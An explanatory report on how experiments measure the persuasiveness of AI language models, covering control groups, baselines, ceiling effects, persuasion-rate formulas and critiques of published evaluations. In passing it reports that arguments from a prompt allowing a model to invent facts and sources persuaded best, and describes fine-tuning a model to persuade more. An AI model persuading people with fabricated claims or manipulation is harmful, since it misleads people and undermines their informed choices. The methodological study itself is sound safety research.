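# Measuring how persuasive AI models are: starting opinions, ceiling effects and the choice of score

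## How a persuasion experiment measures a change of mind

Persuasion experiments on AI measure how far a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can move people's opinions, intentions or actions towards a side the researchers chose beforehand. The method comes from political science and psychology, where researchers have long used it to test campaign messages and advertisements. The result is usually one number per model, such as 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People use this number to compare models with each other, with human persuaders, or with a safety limit.

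Governments and AI companies have practical reasons to measure how persuasive AI models are. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, describes the concerns. If larger models persuade better, whoever controls the largest ones gains political influence. If extra training can make even a small model that runs on a laptop persuasive, many more people can use one for propaganda. A model might also win people over with false claims, or by exploiting what it knows about them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that experiments so far do not track how often a model uses manipulative tactics, or whether those tactics are associated with changes of belief.

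### The standard design

A participant reads a statement, say "Britain should build more nuclear power stations", and rates it from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Some studies use a scale from 1 to 7. The participant then talks with a model instructed to argue for the statement, or reads a text the model wrote, and rates the statement again. Between the two ratings, other participants chat about a neutral topic, watch an unrelated video, or do nothing. Researchers assign participants to these groups at random.

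Hackenburg and colleagues used this design with 76,977 British adults. Each participant answered three questions about one political issue on a 0–100 scale, explained their opinion in writing, and then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model. Immediately afterwards, they answered the same three questions again. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes.

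The experiment includes a control group that doesn't talk with a persuasive model, because other things also change people's answers. Writing out the reasons for a view can make someone reconsider it, and few people give exactly the same rating twice on a 100-point scale. If agreement rises from 46 to 58 among people who talked with the model, part of that rise might have happened anyway, and the control group's answers give an estimate of how much.

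Researchers want to estimate the *average treatment effect*. Each participant has two possible second answers: Y(1), the answer after the persuasive conversation, and Y(0), the answer the same person would have given without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can measure because only one of the two answers can be observed. Researchers can still estimate the average effect. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, so the mean answer of the group that had no persuasive conversation can stand in for the missing Y(0) of the other group. The average doesn't show how much the effect varies between people. A shift of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

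### Three estimates from eight people

The table holds invented ratings from eight people. Four talked with a persuasive model and four had a neutral chat.

| | Persuaded group, before | Persuaded group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 26 | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Second person | 38 | 50 | 42 | 50 |
| Third person | 54 | 62 | 58 | 62 |
| Fourth person | 66 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
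| **Mean** | **46** | **58** | **50** | **53** |

The *before-and-after change* in the persuaded group is 58 − 46 = 12 points. This counts everything that happened between the two questions as the model's effect, including whatever raised the comparison group by 3 points without any persuasion.

The *after-only difference* between the groups, which leaves out the first answers, is 58 − 53 = 5 points. In this draw the persuaded group happened to start 4 points lower, so part of the model's effect only closed that gap and doesn't show up in the 5 points.

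The *adjusted difference* corrects for that head start. To make the correction one has to know how much of a gap in first answers survives into the second answers. In both groups of the table, a person who began 10 points higher than another ended, on average, 7.5 points higher, which is a slope of 0.75. So:

adjusted difference = (58 − 53) − 0.75 × (46 − 50) = 5 + 3 = 8 points.

With real data, a regression estimates the slope. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* points out that two simpler analyses are special cases of this regression. Fixing the slope at 0 gives the after-only difference of 5, and fixing it at 1 gives the difference between the two groups' changes, 12 − 3 = 9.

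The 12 deserves distrust because it is a change from the group's own starting point, and such changes can badly mislead when people use them to compare treatments. Bland and Altman (2011) show this in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*. They simulated a trial with two groups of 30, gave both groups the same average rise, and tested each group against its own starting point. In 37% of 10,000 repetitions, one rise was statistically significant and the other was not. A direct comparison of the groups, adjusted for the first measurement, found a significant difference in only 4.6% of runs, about the 5% expected by chance. They also give the real example of an anti-ageing cream that the press reported as proven. Wrinkles improved significantly in the group that used the cream and not in the placebo group, but the difference between the two groups was not significant.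 Likewise, if model A "significantly changed opinions" and model B did not, that is no evidence that A persuades better than B.

The choice between the after-only and the adjusted figure matters less, because it mainly affects precision. The plain difference between randomised groups is already an unbiased estimate, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Covariate Adjustment* explains, because chance differences in starting opinions average out over many repetitions. Adjustment makes the estimate from a single experiment more precise. If first and second answers correlate at *r*, adjustment reduces the noise variance by roughly *r*², so with a correlation of 0.8 a study needs only about 36% as many people for the same precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) give a similar range in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. To have an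 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, a study that asks only afterwards needs around 1,000 people, and one that asks twice needs 200 to 600.

Asking twice could change the measured effect, because the first question may draw attention to the issue, or people may stick to their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking once with asking twice in six studies and found much the same effects. Jordan and colleagues, with 13,163 Americans and six classic political experiments, found that asking twice shrinks effects slightly but consistently. They still recommend it for most purposes, since the gain in precision usually outweighs the small bias. If asking twice also shrinks effects in conversations with AI, scores from this design are a little too low.

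Readers can easily mistake which estimate a study used. Stafford's newsletter post *Language models are persuasive*, which covers the published version of the British study and a related one on elections, first described persuasion as the shift between people's answers before and after. A correction of 12 December 2025 quotes Ben Tappin, a lead author on the British study, as saying that the outcome is "after-beliefs only", compared between groups, and that earlier beliefs are used only as an adjustment. In the table above, the two methods give 12 and 8 respectively.

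### Two meanings of "baseline"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "baseline", which researchers use in different ways. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), uses it both for control groups and for the opinions that participants report before they interact with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues use it for the first attitude questionnaire and also for models without special persuasion training. Stafford uses it for a written message that conversation is compared with. "Ten points above baseline" can therefore mean ten points above the same participants' starting opinions or ten points above the result in a comparison group.

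This report distinguishes the *starting attitude*, which is the opinion a participant reports before the model argues, from the *comparison condition*, which is what the untreated group gets instead of the persuasive model.

A persuasion score can be positive or negative depending on the comparison condition. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues on propaganda articles. In it, 24.4% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who read an article by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and 47.4% of those who read propaganda written by humans. GPT-3 therefore scores +19.1 percentage points when compared with no article and -3.9 when compared with human propaganda. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) included both kinds of comparison in its experiment on immigration,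 where participants watched an unrelated video, watched a human advocate for 30 to 60 seconds, or talked with a chatbot.

### Ceilings, extreme starters, hints and fading

A *ceiling effect* occurs when the recorded change is too small because answers are already at or near the top of the scale. A *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points, and using a comparison group doesn't remove that limit.

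*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people picked for an extreme first answer to give a less extreme second one, even when nobody tries to persuade them. A comparison group corrects for this if the researchers picked its members in the same way, because its answers shift by the same amount.

*Demand characteristics* are cues that let participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and may lead them to answer accordingly. Randomisation helps only if both groups get the same cues, but participants can guess the researcher's aim more easily from a chatbot that argues hard for one side than from a chat about a neutral topic.

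*Retention* is the effect still present at a later survey divided by the immediate effect in the same people. If a shift of 8 points has shrunk to 4 a month later, retention is 50%.

### What counts as persuasion

Not every study asks for an opinion on a statement. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the experiments that compared AI persuaders directly with human ones. From 112 distinct records they kept seven studies, with 12 separate comparisons and 17,422 participants. The seven recorded quite different things:

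| What the study recorded | Scale | Setting | Model | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance: choosing the answer the persuader pushed | yes or no | conversation during a quiz | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 708 |
| Attitude change | 5 points | political conversation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,900 and 4,511 |
| Attitude change | 5 points | live debate | GPT-4 | 300 and 300 |
| Policy support; intention to act | 5 points | health story | GPT-4 | 348 and 386 |
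| Agreement with a thesis | 5 points | propaganda article | GPT-3 | 4,116 |
| Perceived effectiveness of the message | 5 points | vaccination message | GPT-3 | 802 and 443 |
| Policy support | 101 points | short political text | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 600 and 1,008 |

Perceived effectiveness differs from the other measures because a reader can call a vaccination message convincing without changing how they feel about vaccines. Noels and colleagues therefore class such ratings as a proxy. When a study reported several measures, Hölbling and colleagues preferred intentions and compliance, and they used perceived effectiveness only when nothing else was available.

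To make results from yes-or-no choices and 101-point scales comparable, the meta-analysis converted each one to *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between the AI group's mean and the human group's mean, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers), with a small correction for small samples. The pooled result was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point in the AI's favour, with an interval from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead. AI and human persuaders therefore did about equally well. Because the AI was compared with another persuader, the result doesn't show whether it changed people's minds. It is also limited evidence about current systems, since the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the newest model included was Claude Sonnet 3.7.

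Results also varied widely between studies. I², the share of that variation that goes beyond sampling chance, was 76%. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the subject area or the format (conversation or single message) explained the differences, and none did on its own. Together they seemed to account for 82% of the variation between studies, but that analysis fits six coefficients to 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting. In the same analysis, the GPT-3 family persuades better than GPT-4 when format and subject are held constant. That looks more like an accident of which model appeared in which study than a real difference between the models.

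*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) addressed a similar question using an automated system that searches the literature, extracts the numbers and pools them. Maier and Feuerriegel worked on both this paper and the earlier meta-analysis. The question was worded more loosely this time, allowing comparison with "non-LLM or human-authored control messages". The system included eight studies with 20 results, and only five of those studies were also in the earlier meta-analysis. One of the other three was included by mistake, because it measured which messages people preferred and not whether the messages persuaded them. The pooled effect was g = 0.143, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226 and an I² of 88%.

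Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance used in earlier work on reanalysis. That tolerance is larger than either estimate. Only the second interval excludes zero, so a reader would conclude from the first analysis that there is no detectable difference between AI and human persuasion, and from the second that AI is slightly more persuasive.

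## One pair of results, six ways to score it

Suppose researchers test two models, each against its own comparison group, and ask participants only at the end whether they agree with a statement, yes or no. In model A's experiment, 40% of the comparison group agree, as do 52% of the people who talked with the model. Model B argues about a different issue, on which agreement was already high. In its experiment, 75% of the comparison group agree, as do 83% of the people who talked with the model. There are at least six ways to score these invented results.

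| Score | Model A | Model B | Ahead | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point shift | 52 − 40 = 12 points | 83 − 75 = 8 points | A | How many more people in every hundred agree? |
| Change relative to the comparison group | 12 / 40 = 30% | 8 / 75 = 10.7% | A | By what fraction did support grow? |
| Share of headroom gained | 12 / 60 = 20% | 8 / 25 = 32% | B | Of the people who would not have agreed, what share came over? |
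| Odds ratio | (52/48) / (40/60) = 1.63 | (83/17) / (75/25) = 1.63 | neither | By what factor did the odds of agreeing grow? |
| Shift in standard deviations of the comparison group | 0.12 / 0.49 = 0.24 | 0.08 / 0.43 = 0.18 | A | How large is the shift next to the spread of answers? |
| Final agreement | 52% | 83% | B | How many people agree afterwards? |

Model A is ahead on three scores, model B is ahead on two, and they tie on the odds ratio. Someone who wants to win a referendum would care about the point shift, since every extra supporter counts equally. Final agreement depends mostly on the issue, because 75 of B's 83 percentage points would have been there without any model.

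The relative change depends on which answer one counts. Support for A's statement grew by 30%, but opposition to it fell by 20%, from 60% to 48%. Opposition to B's statement fell by 32%, from 25% to 17%. A is therefore ahead if one counts supporters, but behind if one counts opponents. These percentage falls in opposition equal the shares of headroom gained. The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds are the number who agree divided by the number who don't, so switching the two answers turns 1.63 into 1/1.63 for both models, and they still tie. However, an odds ratio of 1.63 doesn't mean that 63% more people agree.

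When the answer is yes or no, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who agree, so dividing by it adds no information beyond that share. The standard deviation is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards either end, which gives model B a slight advantage here. On a 0–100 rating scale, the standard deviation does add information, because two groups with the same average can differ in how much their members disagree.

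None of the six scores can show which model is more persuasive, because the models argued different issues and B's may have been easier or harder to argue. With 500 people in each group, either lead could also be due to chance, since A's 4-point lead on point shift would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, and B's 12-percentage-point lead on headroom would have a margin of about 19.

### The persuasion rate

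Economists who study media and advertising use the share of headroom gained under the name *persuasion rate*. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) introduced it in *The Fox News effect*, a study of how the arrival of the Fox News channel on local cable changed American voting. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, then used it to compare experiments on voters, shoppers, donors and investors. Their formula is:

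f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treated group and the comparison group who do what the persuader wants, and e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message. y_0 is the share who would have done it if nobody had received a message. Researchers usually can't observe y_0, so they use y_C instead, which is a good approximation if few people in the comparison group got the message or if the effect is small. In the example, everyone assigned to model A talked with it and nobody in the comparison group did, so e_T − e_C = 1 and f = 100 × 0.12 / 0.60 = 20%.

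Two get-out-the-vote experiments that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review show how much exposure can matter. In the 1920s, a reminder card raised voter registration from 33% to 42%, a shift of 9 points and a persuasion rate of 13.4%. In 1998, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, a shift of only 2.4 points. But the canvassers reached just over a quarter of the households, and correcting for this gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%, higher than the card's despite the smaller shift.

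An error in the exposure figure causes an error in the score. Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that got it. From this, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one measures the audience. Such errors are less of a concern in a survey experiment where nearly everyone assigned to a chatbot talks with it, but they would matter if people could ignore the chatbot. If half of model A's group had done so, the same 12-point shift would give a persuasion rate of 40%.

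DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review also describes a clothing retailer's experiment that produced a conflict like the one between A and B. The retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues over eight months instead of 12. Purchases rose by 5% among frequent buyers and 14% among infrequent ones, so the extra catalogues seem to have worked better on infrequent buyers. But the persuasion rate, which the review calculates from the share of customers who bought anything, was 7.0% for frequent buyers and 4.3% for infrequent ones. The two comparisons use slightly different outcomes as well as different formulas, so the formula may not explain the whole reversal.

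The formula also gives the true rate only if the message drives nobody away. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0), the probability that a person agrees after the message, given that they would not have agreed without it. The experiment measures only the net change in agreement. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people would have agreed without the message, and model A puts off 8 of them. To end at 52, it must have won over 20 of the other 60, so its true rate is 33%, not 20%, and slightly higher than B's 32%.

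*Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025) gives the widest range of persuasion rates that the two percentages allow. The lower end is the usual formula, or zero if the shift is negative. The upper end is the share who agree after the message divided by the share who would not have agreed without it, up to a maximum of 100%. The range is 20% to 87% for A and 32% to 100% for B. The upper ends are far-fetched, since A's would require the message to put off everyone who already agreed. But the ranges overlap, so B's higher persuasion rate depends on the assumption that the message puts nobody off. Jun and Lee note that forceful or manipulative messages may provoke resistance, which makes the assumption less safe for a chatbot that argues hard.

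Correcting for exposure can push the score above 100%. Jun and Lee's earlier paper reanalyses an experiment that gave some people a free subscription to *The Washington Post* and later asked how they had voted. In the subscription group, 34.6% reported voting for the Democratic candidate for governor, compared with 29.6% of the others. The subscription raised the share who read a newspaper several times a week only from 49.9% to 56.3%, because many people in both groups already read one. The formula gives 0.050 / 0.064 / 0.704, or about 110%. The first division gives the effect on people who read a paper only because of the subscription, but the second uses everyone's headroom. If these groups differ, the result need not be a proportion of any group. Jun and Lee can conclude only that the rate for the whole sample lies between 7% and 63%.

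The score also depends on who counts as not yet persuaded. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter on Fox News, separates Democratic voters who switched sides from non-voters who turned out. When Jun and Lee leave out people who would not have voted, the lower bound in the newspaper experiment rises from 7.1% to 9.8%. Researchers who test opinions face the same choice about undecided people.

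### The same formula in physics teaching

Physics teachers have argued about the same formula for decades. They give students a test of basic concepts before and after a course, and calculate the *normalised gain*:

g = (final score − starting score) / (100 − starting score)

Hake (1998) popularised normalised gain with *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, a survey of 62 courses and 6,542 students. Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, traces the idea to Frank Gery, who proposed it about thirty years earlier as a measure of how much of a gap teaching closes. Hake wanted to compare schools whose students started at very different levels. Courses with higher starting scores tended to gain fewer points (a correlation of −0.49) and end with higher scores (+0.55), but starting score was almost unrelated to normalised gain (+0.02). Normalised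 gain averaged 0.23 in traditional lecture courses and 0.48 in courses with more discussion and feedback.

Unlike the persuasion rate, this formula has no comparison group, so it shares the weakness of any before-and-after change.

Hake's near-zero correlation did not hold everywhere. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) analysed concept tests from 89 science and mathematics courses and found a correlation of 0.43 between starting score and normalised gain. For Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the standard deviation, the correlation was −0.11. They also compared men and women in 43 courses, and the men started higher in nearly all of them. The men improved more in 33 of these courses by normalised gain but in 22 by Cohen's d, so whether the teaching appeared to favour men depended partly on the formula.

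Coletta and Steinert (2020) replied that students with stronger reasoning skills tend to gain more, and that an analysis that leaves out these skills mistakes their influence for a bias in normalised gain. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024) defend normalised gain as a way of estimating how fast students learn. Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024) studied 4,409 students at one university, where better-prepared students took the course in spring. Both normalised gain and Cohen's d repeatedly rose and fell with the seasons. Their paper, *Beyond normalized gain*, proposes reporting a curve of the average final score for each starting score.

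I think that is also the best option for persuasion tests with enough participants. Dividing by headroom is the right correction if a model is equally likely to win over each unconvinced person on either issue. DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume this when they derive their formula. But the 25% who still reject a popular statement may be unusually stubborn, or the 60% who reject an unpopular one may include many who have never thought about it. The percentages alone can't show which is true.

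The second objection is that the formula gives extreme or undefined values when someone has little or no headroom. Someone who goes from 95 to 100 on a rating scale gains 100% of the headroom, but someone who goes from 95 to 85 scores −200%. For someone who starts at 100, the formula divides by zero. Nissen and colleagues mention individual values as low as about −32 (−3,200%).

Such values can dominate an average. Suppose one person goes from 20 to 60 and another from 98 to 96. Their individual gains are 50% and −100%, which average −25%. But their average rating rises from 59 to 78, a gain of 46%. The same answers make the model look counterproductive or quite persuasive, depending on whether one averages the gains or the ratings. The difference is usually smaller in real classes. For one class of 105 students, Bao gets 0.44 from the averages and 0.36 from the individual gains. But PhysPort's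 *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, notes that most published studies don't specify which method they used.

One fix, from Jeffrey Marx and Karen Cummings, is to divide losses by the starting score instead of the headroom, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. Researchers also disagree about averages across courses. Burkholder and colleagues argued that the gains of whole classes follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or standard deviation. Coletta (2023) disputes this in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*.

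Even the safer version, which averages first, gets noisy near the ceiling. With 500 people per group, the 95% margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points for A's score of 20% and roughly 17 points for B's 32%. A third model that raised agreement from 96% to 97% would score 25%, with a margin of about 49 points. This problem affects some automated AI tests, which use a headroom score for simulated persuadees.

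### "More persuasive among opponents"

Now suppose the two results come from one model and two audiences. The model raises agreement from 40% to 52% in a sceptical audience, and from 75% to 83% in a friendly one. The rise is larger among sceptics (12 points against 8), but that alone doesn't show that the model is more persuasive among them. Statisticians call such a difference in persuasiveness an *interaction*, because the effect of one thing (the model) depends on another (the audience).

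Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explains why such a conclusion can be meaningless. In an invented memory experiment, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, and the share of correct answers falls further under one condition than under the other, so forgetting seems faster in that condition. But the share of correct answers only indirectly measures the quality of the stored memory, which is what the psychologist cares about, and nobody knows exactly how the two are related. Loftus draws four curves that could connect them. With two of them, forgetting is still faster in that condition. With the third it is equally fast in both, and with the fourth it is slower.

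Persuasion has the same problem if what matters is how convinced people are, and the percentage who agree is only a sign of it. Here are the two shifts on three scales, where p is the share who agree and ln is the natural logarithm:

| Scale | Sceptical audience, 40% to 52% | Friendly audience, 75% to 83% | Larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, 100p | 12 | 8 | sceptical |
| Log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) | 0.49 | 0.49 | neither |
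| Log of remaining disagreement, −ln(1 − p) | 0.22 | 0.39 | friendly |

On all three scales, a higher percentage always gets a higher value, but the interaction is present on the first, absent on the second and reversed on the third. The second scale corresponds to the odds ratio and the third to the share of headroom gained, so the six scores conflict partly because they use different scales.

Some interactions survive every order-preserving transformation. Loftus calls these *crossover interactions*, in which the order of the results for one factor depends on the level of the other. Suppose the model raises agreement among sceptics from 40% to 52% but lowers it in the friendly audience from 75% to 70%. No order-preserving scale can turn a fall into a rise, so agreement rises in one audience and falls in the other on all of them. The same goes for two models if the first does better among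 sceptics and the second does better in the friendly audience.

One rise is larger than another on every order-preserving scale only if its range contains the other's. A rise from 40% to 80% is always larger than one from 75% to 78% because it includes the whole of the smaller range. The ranges 40–52% and 75–83% don't overlap, so stretching the scale within either range can make that rise the larger one.

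Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) extend the warning in *Buy three but get only two*. An experiment with two factors, each at two levels, has three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction, and they argue that the smallest of the three can never be interpreted. In the example, the smallest is the interaction, which is 2 points (half the difference between 12 and 8). The audiences differ by 33 points on average, and the model adds 10 on average.

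Loftus sets ceiling and floor effects aside by assuming that none of the percentages is exactly 0 or 100. When everyone in an audience already agrees, they can still become more certain, but a yes-or-no question can't measure that increase.

### When the scores must agree

All six scores rank two models in the same order if researchers test both models on the same issue, with one yes-or-no outcome, against the same comparison group, and on the same people or random samples of those people. The comparison percentage is then the same for both models, and every score rises with the percentage who agree after the conversation.

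If a model C also starts from A's 40% and reaches 49%, it has a point shift of 9, a relative change of 22.5%, a headroom share of 15%, an odds ratio of 1.44 and a shift of 0.18 standard deviations. Model A is ahead on all six scores, including final agreement. Its score is a third higher than C's on everything except the odds ratio and final agreement.

With ratings from 0 to 100, this guarantee can fail even for the same people. Suppose two participants start at 20 and 90. One model moves the first person up by 20 points and doesn't move the second, while another model moves them up by 4 and 6. The first model has the larger average shift, 10 points against 5. But if the score is the average of each person's share of headroom gained, the first model gets 12.5% and the second 32.5%. Almost all of the second model's score comes from the person who started at 90 and gained 6 of the 10 points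 available. Scores that count people who cross the midpoint of the scale, like the one in Google DeepMind's manipulation test, can produce yet another order. In this example they would tie the two models, because neither moved anyone across the midpoint.

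## Two early laboratory scores: Anthropic's rating shift and OpenAI's human percentile

In 2024 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each published a persuasion score for their own models. Anthropic measured how far people's ratings of a claim moved after they read an argument, but it had no group that rated the same claims without reading one. OpenAI asked people to grade arguments and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The models in both tests are several generations old, so neither score shows how persuasive current models are. But researchers still train and test models on Anthropic's data, and OpenAI used its score as evidence on whether a model was safe to release.

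### Anthropic's rating shift

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) covers 28 topics on which its researchers expected few people to have fixed views, such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, for 56 in all. Five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for every claim, using four prompts. One prompt asked for a case that would convince a sceptic, one for the style of an expert persuasive writer and one for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Three people also wrote an argument for each claim, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus.

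A reader saw a claim, rated their support for it from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument in its favour, then rated their support again. The score is the final rating minus the initial one, so a reader who goes from 3 to 5 scores +2. Three readers read each argument. Anthropic averaged their three scores, then averaged across arguments and prompts to get one number per model. The study had 3,832 participants.

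The score rose with each generation. Among small models, Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2, and among large ones Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2, which beat Claude 1.3. Human-written arguments scored highest, but the difference from Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. The prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Most readers either kept their original rating or raised it by one point. Anthropic also tried using models in place of human readers, but the models' scores did not correlate well with people's.

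Opus and the human writers are only approximately tied. The design implies about 672 ratings per model and 504 for the human writers. If individual rating changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is a guess, the gap between Opus and the humans has a 95% margin of error of about 0.12 points. Anthropic also points out that the writers were not experts in persuasion.

### The control with indisputable facts

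The score is the change in a reader's rating, so Anthropic ran a control to measure how much ratings would change without a good argument. Claude 2 wrote arguments against indisputable facts, such as that water freezes at 0°C, and readers rated these facts before and after reading the arguments. The average change was close to zero, and Anthropic concluded that the control had worked as expected.

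However, the control arguments pushed ratings down, while the arguments in the main test pushed them up. Almost everyone presumably starts at or near 7 on the freezing point of water. That makes the control a poor check for most of the problems it might have caught:

- **Drift towards agreement.** Perhaps seeing any claim a second time makes people 0.3 points more favourable to it. On a contested claim where people start at 4, this would add 0.3 to every model's score. On the freezing point of water there is no headroom, so the control would still show zero.
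- **Demand characteristics.** Anthropic acknowledges that some readers may have reported larger shifts to appear persuadable. Moving from 4 to 5 on space ethics is an easy way to be polite. Few people would be polite by saying that they now doubt when water freezes.
- **Regression to the mean.** People rate a familiar fact with little noise, so the control has almost no regression to detect. In the main test, regression shouldn't affect the overall average either, because Anthropic did not select readers by their starting attitude. It does affect any analysis that looks separately at people who started high or low, including Anthropic's own chart of changes by initial rating.
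- **Inattention.** Here the control is informative. Random answers on a 1–7 scale average 4, so if one reader in ten had stopped paying attention before the second question, the average would have fallen by about 0.3 points.

A better control would have asked people to rate the same contested claims twice, with an unrelated text in between. But all the models and the human writers argued for the same 56 claims, so if Anthropic assigned the arguments to readers at random, any drift raised all the scores equally and cancels out in comparisons between them. The finding that newer Claude models persuaded better than older ones is therefore more reliable than any figure for how far they moved people.

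### How other researchers reused the ratings

Anthropic released its claims, arguments and ratings, and other researchers have used them to measure which arguments work. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, describe 3,939 rows, each with one reader's ratings before and after one argument. They trained a small neural network to predict the rating shift from the argument's rhetorical strategies, without giving it the starting rating. Its typical error was 0.82 points, compared with 1.44 and 1.55 when they asked a language model to predict the shift. Most readers' ratings move by 0 or 1 point, so the network may have gained much of this advantage just by learning the usual shift.

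*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took more account of the ends of the scale. It removed readers with extreme starting attitudes because of ceiling and floor effects, then counted an argument as persuasive if the rating rose by more than one point. This excluded readers who started at 7. Any readers who started at 6 and were kept could never count as persuaded, because their ratings could rise by only one point.

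A rating scale can also miss movement away from the persuader. *Tailored Truths* (2025) used a similar rating-change score in an experiment where a model argued against people's views. People who started at the neutral midpoint made up 8% of the interactions but 43.75% of the cases in which someone moved away from the model's position. Neutral people may have less settled opinions, but they also have three points of room in either direction, while the scale cannot record a move away from the model by someone who starts at the far end.

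Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used the rating change to train a model. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of texts in which one is marked as better. Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments for the same claim whose rating changes differed by more than 2 points, and marked the argument with the larger change as better.

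The trouble is that each change came from one reader, and the two readers could have started anywhere. If one argument moves its reader from 2 to 5 and another leaves its reader at 7, the first wins by 3 points, although the second reader already agreed completely. Because the ratings are whole numbers, a winner must be at least 3 points ahead, which gives the following limits:

| Reader's starting rating | Largest possible rise | The argument can win only if the other reader's rating |
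|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | rose by 1 at most |
| 4 | 3 | did not rise |
| 5 | 2 | fell by at least 1 |
| 6 | 1 | fell by at least 2 |
| 7 | 0 | fell by at least 3 |

So an argument can beat one that had no effect only if its own reader started at 4 or below. Two equally good arguments can become winner and loser because of who happened to read them. Regression to the mean makes this worse, because picking the largest changes also picks readers whose first answer was unusually low by chance. One could reduce both problems by comparing each change with the average change among readers who started at the same rating, and by averaging the results from each argument's three readers before making pairs.

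### What the trained models did to 835 people

Dalmiere and colleagues then ran an experiment with 835 Americans. Each participant rated ten political statements, for example on whether to keep the penny or expand the Supreme Court. After rating each statement, they read a text about it for at least 45 seconds and then rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of text. The models tailored their texts to the participant's profile, while the neutral text was the same for everyone. The table's last column shows the change in ratings for each model's group minus the change for the neutral group.

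| Text | Participants | Average change | Change beyond neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 | |
| Small Llama model before persuasion training | 164 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| Same model after fine-tuning on Anthropic's arguments | 175 | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| Same model after further training on preference pairs | 176 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | −0.002 |

The neutral group's ratings also rose slightly. The rise is more than four standard errors above zero and almost a third of the change in the fine-tuned model's group. Anthropic's control could not reveal this kind of drift. Some of the rise may not be drift, because each "neutral" text restated the claim in one sentence, such as "The penny should stay in circulation", and the instructions described it as an argument.

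Fine-tuning on Anthropic's arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive (d = 0.30) than it was before persuasion training. Dalmiere and colleagues also report this as a 73% increase in attitude change, from 0.103 to 0.178. Subtracting the neutral group's change first gives an increase from 0.046 to 0.122, or about 160%. The subtraction doesn't change d, because it lowers both averages equally.

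Training on the preference pairs added almost nothing (d = 0.03). This would be expected if the pairs mostly recorded differences between readers, but Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model may already have learned most of what it could from the dataset during fine-tuning. They also note that a non-significant difference doesn't prove the two versions equal. The successful fine-tuning step used only the claims and arguments, without the rating changes, so its success isn't evidence that the rating change is a good training signal.

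GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text. With these group sizes, the 95% interval for its effect runs from about −0.04 to 0.04, so even the upper end is less than a third of the fine-tuned model's effect. This is surprising, because GPT-4 also had a persuasive prompt and the participants' personal details. Dalmiere and colleagues could not reproduce the large benefit from personalisation that an earlier debate experiment with GPT-4 found.

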